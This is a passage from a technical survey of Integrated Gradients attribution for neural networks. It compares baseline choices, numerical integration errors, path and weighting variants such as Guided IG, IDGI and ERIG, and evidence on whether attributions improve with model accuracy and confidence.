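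What a baseline of zeros represents depends on how the developer codes the data. In Tan's experiments on handwritten digits, black was coded as −0.42 and white as 2.82, so a baseline of zeros was a dark grey image. The meaning of a zero activation in a language model's hidden layers is even less clear.

### Mean, blurred and noisy baselines

No baseline can make IG reliable for every purpose, because an impossibility theorem covers all complete and linear attribution methods. But researchers have proposed several alternatives to a zero baseline, each of which fixes a particular problem.

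The mean baseline sets each feature to its average over the training data. This avoids extreme values such as a blood sugar of 0, but the average of many real inputs may not resemble any of them. For example, the average of the points on a circle is its centre, which isn't on the circle. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* raises this problem for physical systems, whose average state may never occur, especially when there are many variables. A mean baseline also gives zero attribution to any feature whose value equals its average.

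The maximum-distance baseline sets each pixel to the valid value furthest from its current one. No pixel can match this baseline, so even black pixels can receive attribution. But the baseline is roughly a high-contrast negative of the image. Sturmfels and colleagues, who propose it, concede that it contains a lot of information about the image, so it doesn't represent missing information.

A blurred baseline removes detail in a way that people easily understand as missing information. However, a pixel that resembles its neighbours hardly changes when blurred, so IG is biased towards edges and fine texture over smooth surfaces. The user must also choose how strongly to blur the image. A slight blur may leave the prediction almost unchanged, in which case the scores sum to almost zero.

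Noise baselines don't systematically favour any colour or texture. A uniform baseline draws each pixel at random from the valid range, and a Gaussian baseline adds Gaussian noise to the input image. But a single random baseline makes the attributions random too, even for a perfect model. In the linear example, if we draw both baseline values uniformly between 0 and 1, $b$ ranks above $a$ 25% of the time. If we instead add independent Gaussian noise of equal variance to each input, $b$ has the larger absolute score about 30% of the time.

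Averaging over many draws solves the problem for uniform noise, and the scores settle at 1 and 0.5. For Gaussian noise, both scores settle at zero because the noise raises and lowers each feature equally often, so the contributions cancel out in a linear model. Image classifiers are not linear, and for them the average shows roughly how the output at the image differs from the output at noisy versions of it.

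### Sampling baselines from the data

Expected gradients, a method by Erion and colleagues, uses real examples as baselines and averages over them:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\ \alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

Here $D$ is usually the training data. In practice, software repeatedly draws a training example and a random point on the path from it to the input, computes one term for each draw, and averages several hundred terms. The scores sum to the model's output at the input minus its average output over the data.

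Expected gradients removes the blindness to a single colour and starts every path from a realistic input. Sturmfels and colleagues demonstrate the method on handwritten digits altered so that the brightness of the top left corner encodes the label. The network reached more than 99% accuracy, and they confirmed that it relied heavily on the corner patch by removing the patch from the test images. The expected gradients maps highlighted the patch. For the digit 0 the patch is black, so IG with a black baseline must give it a score of zero.

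A user still has to choose $D$. In a linear model, expected gradients gives the same scores as the mean baseline, so an applicant with exactly average income gets zero for income, however much weight the model puts on it. That is correct if the user wants to compare the applicant with the average one. A bank explaining a rejection might prefer to sample only from approved applicants. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) cites a particle physics study in which baselines drawn from background events gave more meaningful attributions than all-zero baselines. *Weighted Average Gradients for Feature Attribution* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes weighting the baselines instead of treating them all as equally suitable.

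When the baseline is another photograph, the points along the path are still unrealistic because they are overlays of the two images. Averaging over baselines as well as path points also takes more samples before the scores sum to the correct total. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) found that this method often exaggerates the importance of irrelevant background, possibly because backgrounds vary so much between photographs that the input and baseline differ greatly there.

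### The maximum-entropy baseline

A black image may look uninformative to a person but not to a network that distinguishes black pictures from white ones. Tan therefore defines the baseline by the network's own uncertainty. It is the input for which the predicted probabilities have the highest entropy:

$$x' = \arg\max_x\ H\big(\mathrm{softmax}(f(x))\big).$$

Gradient ascent on the input finds it, once for each network. In a simpler version, every feature has the same value.

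Tan first tested the idea on synthetic tables whose labels depended on known features. A small network predicted the labels with 100% accuracy, so the correct attributions were known too. Tan tried every uniform baseline in the data's range, and the baseline that gave the most accurate attributions was close to the one with the highest entropy.

Handwritten digits have no known correct attributions, so Tan pooled the maps of 17 attribution methods as a substitute. On two of four networks, the best uniform baseline and the entropy peak were both near zero, which may explain why zero baselines often work. On the other two, the entropy peak was far from zero, and the best baselines moved only part of the way towards it. A vote among attribution methods is weak evidence of faithfulness, and the pool included IG itself.

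The definition also allows different rankings. The baselines (0, 0) and (0.5, −1) in the earlier example both have maximum entropy, and gradient ascent could end at either, depending on where it starts. Gradient ascent could also end at an image unlike any in the training data.

Martino and Tschiatschek instead start from the input and change it step by step until the prediction is close to uniform, adding up gradients along the way. If the prediction is already uniform, there is no path and nothing to attribute. They note that the target could also be a tie between two chosen classes. Across six ImageNet classifiers, the method clearly improved one faithfulness score and was only competitive on the others. *UNI* (2024) also computes a separate baseline for each input by changing the input in the direction that most quickly makes the network "unlearn" its prediction. Tan would object to both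 on the grounds that a baseline shouldn't contain information about the input.

### Training a network to accept missing features

A network that receives one number per pixel cannot distinguish a black pixel from a missing one. *Exploring unfairness in Integrated Gradients based attribution methods* proposes Integrated Certainty Gradients, which gives the network a second number for each feature, its certainty. Training randomly degrades some features and lowers their certainty, so the network learns to predict from incomplete inputs. The baseline is an input in which every feature has zero certainty.

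A black pixel can now receive a score, because it differs from the baseline in certainty. The network was also trained on incomplete inputs, so its output at the baseline should be less arbitrary. For example, if 30% of the training emails were spam, a well-trained filter should assign a spam probability of about 0.3 to an email whose features are all missing.

The paper constructs scenarios where zero, mean and Gaussian baselines and expected gradients all fail, and reports that the new method avoids these failures. Because the scenarios were designed to expose the failures, they don't show how common the failures are in ordinary data. The method also can't explain an existing network that lacks certainty inputs. A developer would have to train a new network, which might rank features differently just because it is a different network.

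### Which baseline scores best

Researchers usually use some form of the deletion test to compare baselines. Tan's version replaces pixels that have positive attribution scores with the maximum-entropy baseline and measures how much the network's certainty drops. The table shows the average test scores, where higher is better.

| Baseline | Fully connected network, digits | Convolutional network, digits | ResNet18, small photographs |
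|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.272 | 0.531 | 0.383 |
| Black | 0.250 | 0.504 | 0.381 |
| White | 0.188 | 0.446 | 0.396 |
| Training average | 0.274 | 0.503 | 0.382 |
| Blurred | 0.274 | 0.517 | 0.379 |
| Maximum distance | 0.131 | 0.382 | 0.379 |
| Uniform noise | 0.210 | 0.471 | 0.447 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.274 | 0.493 | 0.451 |
| Maximum entropy, one value | 0.277 | 0.542 | 0.390 |
| Maximum entropy, any values | 0.321 | 0.511 | 0.445 |
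| Random scores instead of IG | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0.322 |

All three networks had test accuracies above 95%, so poor training can't explain the differences. A version of the maximum-entropy baseline scored best on both digit networks, but the test gives it an advantage by replacing pixels with the same baseline. Despite this advantage, Gaussian noise scored slightly better on the photographs.

Any deletion test also depends on a choice of baseline, because the replacement for a deleted pixel is itself a kind of baseline. Sturmfels and colleagues compared baselines on 1,000 ImageNet photographs by deleting the top-ranked pixels. Uniform noise and samples from the training data did better than most other baselines, and the blurred baseline did equally well when they deleted pixels by blurring them. When they instead removed a box around the centre of each map, all the baselines performed about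 the same, and only slightly better than random maps.

A baseline's effect also varies between networks and between measures. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* tried twelve baselines with its variant of IG and found no systematic pattern across networks. On one measure, replacing a baseline of zeros with uniform noise raised the score from 0.591 to 0.618 for one network and lowered it from 0.489 to 0.455 for another. A baseline made by shuffling blocks of the image gave the first network its best result on one measure and its worst on two others.

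The choice of baseline can decide which attribution method appears better. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* compared plain IG with Guided IG, which follows a different path, on 500 ImageNet photographs. Guided IG scored higher with a baseline of zeros (0.254 to 0.156), but plain IG scored higher with a blurred baseline (0.304 to 0.288).

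## Errors from the path and its numerical approximation

Even with the network, input and baseline fixed, IG scores and the resulting ranking can vary with the path between the baseline and the input and with the number of points the software samples along it.

Software rarely solves the IG integral exactly. Sundararajan and colleagues replace it with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IG}}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

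The gradient at each point stands in for the whole stretch of path just before it. The exact scores add up to the change in output, but the approximate ones may not. The completeness gap measures the discrepancy as a fraction of that change:

$$\text{gap} = \left|\frac{\sum_i \widehat{\mathrm{IG}}_i(x) - \big(F(x)-F(x')\big)}{F(x)-F(x')}\right|.$$

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximated the integral to within 5%, though they used up to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network. They advise developers to check that the attributions add up to approximately the difference between the model's outputs at the input and the baseline, and to add steps if they don't.

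### A small gap with a reversed ranking

The sum can be almost perfect when the individual scores are badly wrong. Let $s$ be the logistic function and take

$$F(a,b) = 0.634\,s\big(100(a-0.55)\big) + 0.366\,s\big(100(b-0.50)\big).$$

The output rises sharply by 0.634 as $a$ passes 0.55, and by 0.366 as $b$ passes 0.50. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), exact IG assigns 0.634 to $a$ and 0.366 to $b$. This ranking is faithful because setting either feature back to zero lowers the output by exactly that feature's score.

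With ten steps, the software samples the path at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The sample at 0.5 falls where the output is most sensitive to $b$, so the sum applies that slope to a tenth of the path, although the slope is that steep only briefly. The output is most sensitive to $a$ midway between two samples, so the sum leaves out most of the increase due to $a$.

| Steps | Score for $a$ | Score for $b$ | Sum | Completeness gap |
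|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.084 | 0.915 | 0.9996 | 0.04% |
| 20 | 0.835 | 0.482 | 1.317 | 32% |
| 40 | 0.641 | 0.370 | 1.012 | 1.2% |
| 80 | 0.634 | 0.366 | 1.000 | below 0.01% |

Using ten steps reverses the ranking, but the gap is only 0.04% because the error in $a$ almost cancels the error in $b$. When the number of steps is doubled, the gap rises to 32%. A user who stopped at the first step count with a gap below 5% would have kept the wrong ranking. It is safer to keep doubling the number of steps until the individual scores stop changing.

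Too few steps can also make a stable attribution look unstable. If both features rise from 1 to 1.1, the exact scores stay the same, but the ten-step scores become 1.74 and 0.04 because the sample points have moved and one now falls on the steepest point for $a$. A researcher could easily think the network caused this reversal.

*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the completeness error, before dividing by the change in output, equals the numerical error in the integral of the features' summed contributions. The completeness error is therefore a good check on the total, but it can miss errors in individual features that cancel each other out.

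### The same problem in real networks

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) measured the errors in individual scores by computing IG exactly. A ReLU network is linear as long as no neuron switches on or off, so its gradient is constant between switches. The paper's algorithm follows the line from baseline to input, finds every switch, and multiplies the gradient on each segment by the segment's length. The algorithm often takes only seconds for networks with more than 60,000 neurons.

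They applied it to three networks trained on CIFAR10 photographs. The usual approximation used enough steps for its scores to add up to roughly the right total, but the scores still had an average relative error of 25% to 45%. The usual check can therefore pass when individual scores are far off, although we can't tell from these errors how many pixels changed places in the ranking. The trapezoidal rule, which averages the gradients at the two ends of each step, was more accurate with fewer samples. It wouldn't have helped in the worked example, where it gives practically the same scores because the gradients at both ends of the path are close to zero.

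The number of steps needed varies between inputs. *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients* (Makino, Asazuma and colleagues, 2024) tested BERT and RoBERTa on text classification. For a large BERT model and 100 news texts, about 60 texts reached a gap of 5% within 100 steps, and 98 did so within 1,000. But some texts had gaps above 700% even at 5,000 steps. Adding steps sometimes widened the gap. One text had its largest error at 270 steps and its smallest at 870, because only the finer grid sampled a narrow spike in the gradient.

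Makino and colleagues found that when the gap was large, the error was concentrated in a few features, and this kind of error changes feature rankings. They recommend increasing the number of steps separately for each input until the gap stops changing.

An ambiguous output can inflate the gap, because the formula divides by the change in output. In the earlier model with the logit $0.04a + 0.02b$, the output changed by only 0.015, so an error of 0.003 in the sum of the attributions would be a gap of 20%. For the three-link email, the same error would be a gap of 0.3%. A large percentage may therefore reflect a small change in output more than a bad approximation, so it helps to report the absolute error too.

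Larger language models seem to need more steps than the usual defaults. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tried 100 to 1,500 steps and settled on 500 for Falcon, Llama and Mistral models and 1,000 for Qwen. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) also checked the ranking directly, though it scored routes through a network, not input features. The sum was within 1% at the lowest step count. By 64 steps, the top-ranked routes overlapped by more than 90% with those found at 512 steps for the vast majority of images.

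Another option is to place the sample points better. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) estimates an upper bound on the error of a sum that uses the gradient $g$ at the start of each step:

$$\text{error} \lesssim \tfrac12\sum_k |g'(\alpha_k)|\,(\alpha_{k+1}-\alpha_k)^2.$$

Its algorithm chooses the points that minimise this bound, which puts more of them where the gradient changes quickly. The estimate assumes that the steps are short enough for the gradient to change smoothly between samples. With ten equal steps in the worked example, it gives an upper bound of about 0.002 on the error for $b$, but the true error is 0.55. The estimate misses the spike because the sample at 0.50 falls on its peak, where $g'$ is zero. The algorithm has to detect a spike before it can place more points around it.

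### What more steps can't fix

Even with an exact integral and a realistic baseline, the path can run through inputs that never occur and give a misleading ranking. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are each either present (1) or absent (0), and compare two models:

$$F = 2a + b, \qquad G = 2a + b + 6ab(1-a).$$

The extra term in $G$ is zero whenever $a$ is 0 or 1, so the two models agree on every possible input. But the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs through values such as (0.5, 0.5), where they differ. For $F$, exact IG gives $a$ a score of 2 and $b$ a score of 1. For $G$, it gives $a$ 1 and $b$ 2. In both models, removing $a$ lowers the output by 2 and removing $b$ lowers it by 1, so IG's ranking for $G$ fails a deletion test.

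Saturation is another problem with the exact integral. Miglani and colleagues tested three ImageNet classifiers on 2,500 photographs, splitting the path where the logit had completed 90% of its total change and computing separate scores for the two parts. In Inception-v3, the logit reached that point after only 28% of the path, on average. The rest of the path produced a tenth of the change in the logit, but its scores were about 2.5 times as large as those from the first part. The ratio was about 1.8 for ResNet-50 and 1.7 for VGG-19.

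A flat stretch of the path can produce large scores because the features' effects can each be large but cancel, leaving the output unchanged. For example, if two pixels brighten equally and have gradients of 50 and −50, the output stays the same but both pixels get large scores. These scores may not average out along the path, because gradients at different points on it tend to be correlated, as Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues found in *Guided Integrated Gradients*.

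Scores from a flat stretch of the path can be faithful, as they are in the earlier model with the logit $2a - 2b$, whose output is flat along the whole path. For the photographs, Miglani and colleagues compared the effects of removing the top-ranked pixels first and removing the bottom-ranked pixels first. A larger difference suggests a more faithful ranking. For Inception-v3, the difference was 0.284 with scores from the climb, 0.249 with full IG and 0.157 with scores from the flat part. The scores from the climb also changed least when the researchers added small disturbances to the input. The other two networks showed the same order on both measures.

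Split IG integrates gradients only over the part of the path where the model's output is still rising. Its attributions omit the last 10% of the total change in output, and the user has to choose a threshold. The paper that introduced the method suggests first plotting the output along the path to see whether it saturates.

### Taking another path

The choice of path can change the attributions when features interact. For the product $ab$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the straight path gives each feature an attribution of 0.5. If the path instead raises $a$ to 1 before changing $b$, the output stays at zero until $b$ changes, so $b$ gets the full attribution of 1.

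Guided IG uses the network's gradients to choose the order in which pixels change. At each step, it takes the pixels that have not yet reached their final values and moves only the 10% with the smallest absolute derivatives towards the input image. Pixels with larger derivatives move later, which is meant to keep the path away from regions where irrelevant pixels have large gradients.

Kapishnikov and colleagues measured noise on closed paths, which run from an image through two random points and back. They argue that every pixel's correct score on such a path is zero, because the scores average to zero over all such paths. Guided IG reduced the mean squared error by about three quarters on Inception and by similar amounts on two other networks. This is evidence of less noise, but a method that always returned zeros would also get a perfect score on this test.

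Kapishnikov and colleagues also measured agreement with human annotations, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On ImageNet photographs, Guided IG raised the score for Inception from 0.655 to 0.712. On retinal images used to diagnose diabetic eye disease, it lowered the score from 0.833 to 0.619. Guided IG's path can pass through strange images in which some pixels have their final brightness and others are still black. They therefore added anchors, points where the path must return to the straight line. With 20 anchors, the retinal score rose to 0.863 and the ImageNet score fell slightly to 0.696.

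Guided IG lacks some useful properties of plain IG. Each step depends on the previous one, so software can't compute the steps for one image in parallel. Each network also has its own path, so the average of several networks' maps is no longer the map of their averaged output. *Strengthening Interpretability* (Singhi and Kumari, 2024) reports very different Guided IG maps for the same image on a GPU and a CPU, possibly because tiny rounding differences changed which pixels moved first.

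Other methods fix the order in advance or search for a new baseline along with the path. Blur IG starts from a heavily blurred image and sharpens it, so the user doesn't need to choose a baseline. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* adds the dominant structure of the image before the fine detail. *IG2* (2024) builds both the baseline and the path from gradients that involve a counterfactual example. The paper illustrates the benefit with the maximum of two features, where the smaller feature gets no score on the straight path but gets one on IG2's path. Neither answer is clearly wrong, as with the minimum of two features.

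### Changing the weights

A method can also keep the path but weight the gradients along it differently. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) gives more weight to gradients from the part of the path where the logit changes quickly. In one example, the gradient 2% of the way from the baseline gave an excellent attribution map by itself.

Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, instead give more weight to gradients near the input. They average IG over baselines along the straight path, and prove that when the baselines are evenly spread, this is the same as multiplying the gradient at each point by $\alpha$. If the gradients contain independent noise, the variance of the scores falls to a third of IG's. They confirmed this reduction on three small functions with artificial noise.

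The reduction in noise is of limited use because the weighting also shrinks the scores. If a feature's gradient is constant, its score falls to 50% of its former value and the standard deviation of the noise falls to 58%, so the noise is slightly larger relative to the score than before. In a network like Inception-v3, this weighting would also shrink the contributions from the early part of the path, where the output climbs, and keep most of those from the later part, where it is flat. The weighted scores add up to the output at the input minus the average output along the path, instead of minus the output at the baseline.

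Important Direction Gradient Integration (IDGI), which Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023), in *IDGI*, proposed, starts from the observation that most of each step doesn't change the output. A step has one component along the gradient, which accounts for the change, and one at right angles to it, which has practically no effect. IG multiplies the gradient by the whole step. Yang and colleagues regard the scores from the second component as noise and remove them. If the output changes by $d$ during a step and the gradient is $g$, feature $i$ gets

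$$\frac{g_i^2}{\sum_j g_j^2}\,d.$$

The part that IDGI removes can contain real information. For the model $2a - b$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), IG gives $a$ and $b$ scores of 2 and −1, while IDGI gives them 0.8 and 0.2. Both pairs sum to 1, but IDGI gives $b$ a positive score even though $b$ lowers the output. When a prediction is ambiguous, IDGI can remove all of the information. For the logit $2a - 2b$, it gives both features zero because the output never changes along the path.

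IDGI also makes the completeness check useless. It divides up the actual change in output at every step, so the scores always add up to the total change, however few steps the user takes. With ten steps in the worked example, it assigns 0.006 to $a$ and 0.994 to $b$, and the completeness gap is exactly zero.

Yang and colleagues tested IDGI on 11 ImageNet classifiers, combined with IG, Guided IG and Blur IG. One test starts from a blank image, inserts pixels in order of attribution and tracks how quickly the probability rises. IDGI improved the insertion score in every combination, for example from 0.348 to 0.478 for IG on Inception-v3. When Singhi and Kumari repeated the tests on ten classifiers, IDGI usually helped but slightly worsened Blur IG's insertion scores on three of them. They also found that IDGI depended more on the number of steps. On DenseNet121, going from 32 to 128 steps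 raised IDGI's insertion score from 0.290 to 0.374, but IG's only from 0.124 to 0.127. Both studies used only images that the networks had classified correctly, so they don't show whether IDGI helps when a network is wrong.

### Steadier maps and faithful maps

Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients (ERIG), from November 2026, modifies the same idea. It also divides up the change in output at each step, but with the weights

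$$w_i = \frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}}.$$

A low temperature $\tau$ concentrates the scores on the features with the largest gradients, while a high one spreads them almost equally. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* derives these weights as the most even ones that still put a required amount of weight on sensitive features. It also proves a bound on how much a small disturbance of the input can change the scores, provided the network and its gradients change smoothly. The part of the bound that comes from changes in the weights is proportional to $1/\tau$, so it shrinks as the temperature rises.

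The tests covered 11 networks, six on ImageNet and five on pet photographs, with 200 steps and a black baseline. On ranking-based fidelity tests such as insertion and deletion, ERIG scored an average of 0.44% higher than the best competing method on ImageNet and 0.40% lower on the pet photographs. Across both datasets, its overlap with human outlines of the objects was about 24% better than that of the next-best method, and its stability was about 47 times better. The table shows the results for one ImageNet network, ResNet101.

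| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Overlap with outline (higher is better) | Relative instability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.395 | 0.388 | 0.078 | 30.3 |
| Blur IG | 0.310 | 0.430 | 0.064 | 12.5 |
| Guided IG | 0.381 | 0.577 | 0.045 | 88.4 |
| IDGI | 0.492 | 0.321 | 0.021 | 18.7 |
| ERIG | 0.489 | 0.327 | 0.162 | 1.1 |

IDGI did best on the two tests of how faithfully a map ranks features, but its maps overlapped least with the human-drawn outline. Guided IG did worse than plain IG on the deletion test for all six ImageNet networks, despite its cleaner-looking maps.

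The 47-fold gain in stability depends partly on the measure used. Two of the three stability measures use the raw change in the scores, so dividing every score by a thousand would improve the results a thousandfold without changing the scores' ranking. The third, shown in the table, divides that change by the size of the scores. On that measure, ERIG beat the next-best method by a factor of 1.4 to 13 on the ImageNet networks, compared with 31 to 200 on one of the raw measures.

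Like IDGI, ERIG cannot identify opposing features, and its completeness check is uninformative. Unlike IG and IDGI, it also assigns nonzero attribution to features that don't affect the output. Suppose the output is $2a$ and a second feature has no effect. With $\tau = 3$, the setting that worked well in the paper, ERIG attributes 1.58 to $a$ and 0.42 to the second feature.

A more stable map can also be more faithful, as Split IG's was for the photographs. But ERIG improved stability far more than ranking fidelity, and raising its temperature, $\tau$, can improve stability while reducing fidelity. As $\tau$ approaches infinity, every feature gets an equal share of the change in output, so the map becomes very stable but useless for ranking. In the paper's tests, the noise measure kept improving as $\tau$ rose, while fidelity peaked when $\tau$ was around 3 and then declined.

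## Whether attributions improve with the model's accuracy and confidence

Several studies report that gradient attributions tend to score better when the model is more accurate, or when the prediction is confident or correct. But most of these studies measured the attributions' stability or agreement with annotations, and both can change with accuracy while faithfulness stays the same.

### Accuracy and agreement with experts

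In *Studying and Exploiting the Relationship Between Model Accuracy and Explanation Quality*, Jia, Frank and colleagues (2021) trained seven image networks on each of two datasets. The first has photographs of 200 bird species, with a box around each bird. The second has 534 photographs, some of which show kahikatea, a New Zealand conifer. Experts marked the pixels that belong to the trees. The researchers explained the networks' predictions with four gradient-based methods. These included GradientShap, which works much like expected gradients, but not IG.

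They scored each map by the probability that a random pixel inside the annotation has a higher attribution than a random pixel outside it. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table shows the correlation between this score and accuracy across the networks. The middle column repeats the bird calculation without AlexNet, the least accurate network.

| Method | Birds | Birds, without AlexNet | Trees |
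|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.56 | −0.03 | 0.74 |
| Plain gradient | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| GradientShap | 0.52 | −0.52 | 0.67 |
| Backpropagation | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.79 |

AlexNet classified only 49.5% of the birds correctly, compared with 61.4% to 76.5% for the other networks. Without AlexNet, the correlation falls to nearly zero for three methods and turns negative for GradientShap, so the bird results mostly reflect one weak network with weak attribution maps. With only seven networks, even a correlation of 0.70 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.95.

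The tree networks were similarly accurate, correctly classifying between 100 and 106 of the 108 test images. Their maps agreed little with the experts' markings, with 22 of the 28 scores below 0.6 and two below 0.5.

Jia and colleagues also followed each network through 50 epochs, or passes through the training data. Accuracy and annotation agreement rose together in every case, with correlations from 0.21 to 0.97 for the birds and from 0.36 to 0.80 for the trees. The 0.21 is odd, because annotation agreement for the same maps had a correlation of −0.95 with the network's loss. Any two quantities that rise during training will correlate, so 50 epochs are much weaker evidence than 50 separate networks would be.

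The link still helped somewhat in choosing among a network's 50 saved versions when the researchers had few validation images. Choosing by the best mixture of accuracy and annotation agreement gave higher test accuracy than choosing by accuracy alone for six of the seven networks, but the gain was always less than one percentage point.

Attributions can come to agree better with experts' annotations during training even if the attribution method is perfectly faithful throughout. Suppose a network's logit is $b + 4s$ early in training and $4b + s$ later, where $b$ is the presence of a bird and $s$ the presence of sky. For a picture with both, and a baseline with neither, IG puts 20% of the attribution on the bird at first and 80% later. The network also becomes more accurate if birds predict the label better than sky does. At both stages, deleting either feature lowers the logit by exactly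 that feature's score, so the attributions are equally faithful, and they agree better with the experts only because the network changed.

### Confidence and chest X-rays

Near a tie, the gradient of the softmax probability is large, so ambiguity alone does not make an attribution especially vulnerable to noise. Attribution maps could still agree less with experts when the classifier is unsure. Researchers tested this on chest X-rays by applying Grad-CAM to a classifier that detects ten kinds of finding, such as an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung. They compared the area each map highlighted with the area radiologists had outlined, dividing the overlap by the combined area. Across 2,365 cases, the rank correlation between the classifier's confidence and this ratio was 0.285.

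Part of this correlation may come from classification errors. In a false positive, the classifier reports a finding where the radiologists outlined nothing, so the overlap is zero whatever the map highlights. If false positives tended to have lower confidence than true positives, confidence and overlap would correlate across all the cases even if every true positive had the same overlap. False negatives have a similar effect because the researchers blanked the map whenever the classifier's probability was below a threshold.

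A second analysis left out both kinds of error and checked only whether the map's highest-scoring point fell inside the outline. Confidence correlated positively with success for just four of the ten findings. The size of a finding may also matter, because maps overlapped more with large findings and a classifier might be more confident about those too.

We can't tell from low overlap alone whether the model or the attribution method is at fault. The classifier may have relied on the wrong part of the X-ray, which a faithful map would then highlight. Or it may have relied on the right part and the map misplaced it. The classifier and the map could also both be wrong. The classifier was excellent at detecting support devices such as pacemakers and tubes, but the map's highest-scoring point fell on the device only 35.5% of the time. Seven attribution methods, including IG, agreed with the outlines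 less well than a second group of radiologists did, and the same uncertainty applies to each.

How well an attribution map matches the annotation also depends heavily on how much of the picture the target fills. In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) applied Grad-CAM to a brain-scan classifier that was 97.9% accurate. The highest point of the map fell inside the tumour for only 20% of the scans. For a classifier of everyday photographs, the highest point fell inside the labelled object 89% of the time. The objects filled 44% of the picture on average, while the tumours filled only a few percent.

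Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues allowed for this by dividing the share of each map's total that fell inside the target by the target's share of the picture. A completely even map would score 1. The typical score was 1.65 for the brain scans and 1.53 for the photographs, so most of the apparent difference disappears.

### Accuracy and stable rankings

Liu and Udell (2020), in *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations*, also found that feature rankings became more stable on average as model accuracy rose. Using 25 tabular datasets, they lowered accuracy by training models on progressively smaller samples. At each sample size, they trained models on 200 different samples and compared the resulting rankings, giving more weight to changes near the top. The study provides no direct evidence about gradients, because it used logistic regressions, additive models and ensembles of decision trees,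 with explanations from SHAP, LIME or the models' own coefficients and scores.

The design can't separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of the amount of data. In the earlier model with the logit $0.04a + 0.02b$, an error of 0.05 in each weight gave a 39% chance of reversing the ranking. Four times as much data would roughly halve the errors and lower that chance to 29%. The model's accuracy would stay close to 50%, because the two features barely predict the label. Better estimates of the weights make the ranking more stable, and they often, but not always, raise accuracy too. High accuracy doesn't guarantee stable rankings either, as with the seizure detectors of Black and colleagues.

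Liu and Udell also report what they call trueness, the share of the 200 models that gave the most common ranking of the top three features. Trueness also rose with accuracy. They present it as an upper limit on the chance of getting the true ranking. Trueness would be perfect even if all 200 models gave the same wrong ranking.

Mikriukov and colleagues looked at uncertainty instead of accuracy. In their image test, they added noise to 100 photographs of tomato leaves. At each noise level, they averaged both the network's epistemic uncertainty and the similarity between the IG maps of the clean and noisy photographs. The rank correlation between these averages was −1.0, which means only that average uncertainty rose and average similarity fell each time the noise increased. It doesn't show that, at a given noise level, the photographs with more uncertain predictions had less stable maps.

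They did compare individual cases in three tabular datasets, using SHAP on random forests. When they added the same amount of noise to every case, the rankings were clearly least stable for the most uncertain third. This is better evidence that high epistemic uncertainty can be a sign of instability, though it doesn't cover IG.

Their evidence on faithfulness is weaker. They removed the features that SHAP ranked highest and measured how far the log-odds moved. The log-odds moved further for the least uncertain cases, so they concluded that those explanations were more faithful. But they didn't compare this with removing features in random order, and the log-odds can move further even when the ranking is no better. For example, ranking $a$ first is correct for both of the logits $0.04a + 0.02b$ and $4a + 2b$, but removing it moves the first by 0.04 and the second by 4.

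In another test, they added meaningless noise features to the data and retrained the models. SHAP assigned more importance to these features in uncertain cases. If the retrained models used the noise features in those cases, the attributions were faithful to the models.

### A weather model's worst forecasts

In *GNN-VIEW*, Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026) tested IG on a model's worst predictions. Their model forecasts the weather six hours ahead with a graph neural network, which passes information between connected points on the globe. Its input is about 4.8 million numbers describing the atmosphere at two earlier times. The numbers are grouped into 166 fields, each covering one variable at one of the two times, such as the temperature at a certain height. The IG baseline sets each field to its long-term average.

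Each explanation was for one forecast value, meaning one variable at one place and time. The researchers explained 50 values chosen at random from about a year of test data and the 50 with the largest errors. Many of the largest errors were in vertical air movement high in the atmosphere, so they took at most ten values from any one family of variables.

They ran three deletion tests, each with a control:

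- They set single input numbers to their average, starting with the largest IG scores, and measured how far the forecast moved. For comparison, they removed numbers in random order and in an order based on the size of the input fields.
- They removed whole fields in order of their share of the attribution, and compared this with removing fields in random order.
- They removed each of the 166 fields alone and correlated the change in the forecast with the field's share of the IG attribution. As a control, they correlated the same changes with the size of the field's input values.

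The last control matters because IG multiplies by the distance from the baseline, so it could favour fields with large values even if the model ignored them. The model has a direct connection that copies the variable's previous value at the same place into the forecast. The researchers did not remove that value in the first two tests, because any ranking that put it first would have looked faithful.

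IG passed the tests for both the worst forecasts and the random ones. Removing inputs in the order of their IG scores changed the forecasts more than removing them in the control orders did, and IG identified the influential fields better than the size of the inputs did. Input times gradient also did well. The design favours IG in one respect, because both IG's baseline and the deletion tests use an average to represent a missing input.

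Lucatelli and colleagues ran the randomization test by replacing all the weights at once instead of layer by layer. They repeated it with five random seeds and compared the trained model's attributions with those of the random models. As a control, they also compared the random models' attributions with one another. For both groups of forecasts, the random models' attributions were more similar to one another than to the trained model's, so training had changed the attributions more than a new set of random weights would.

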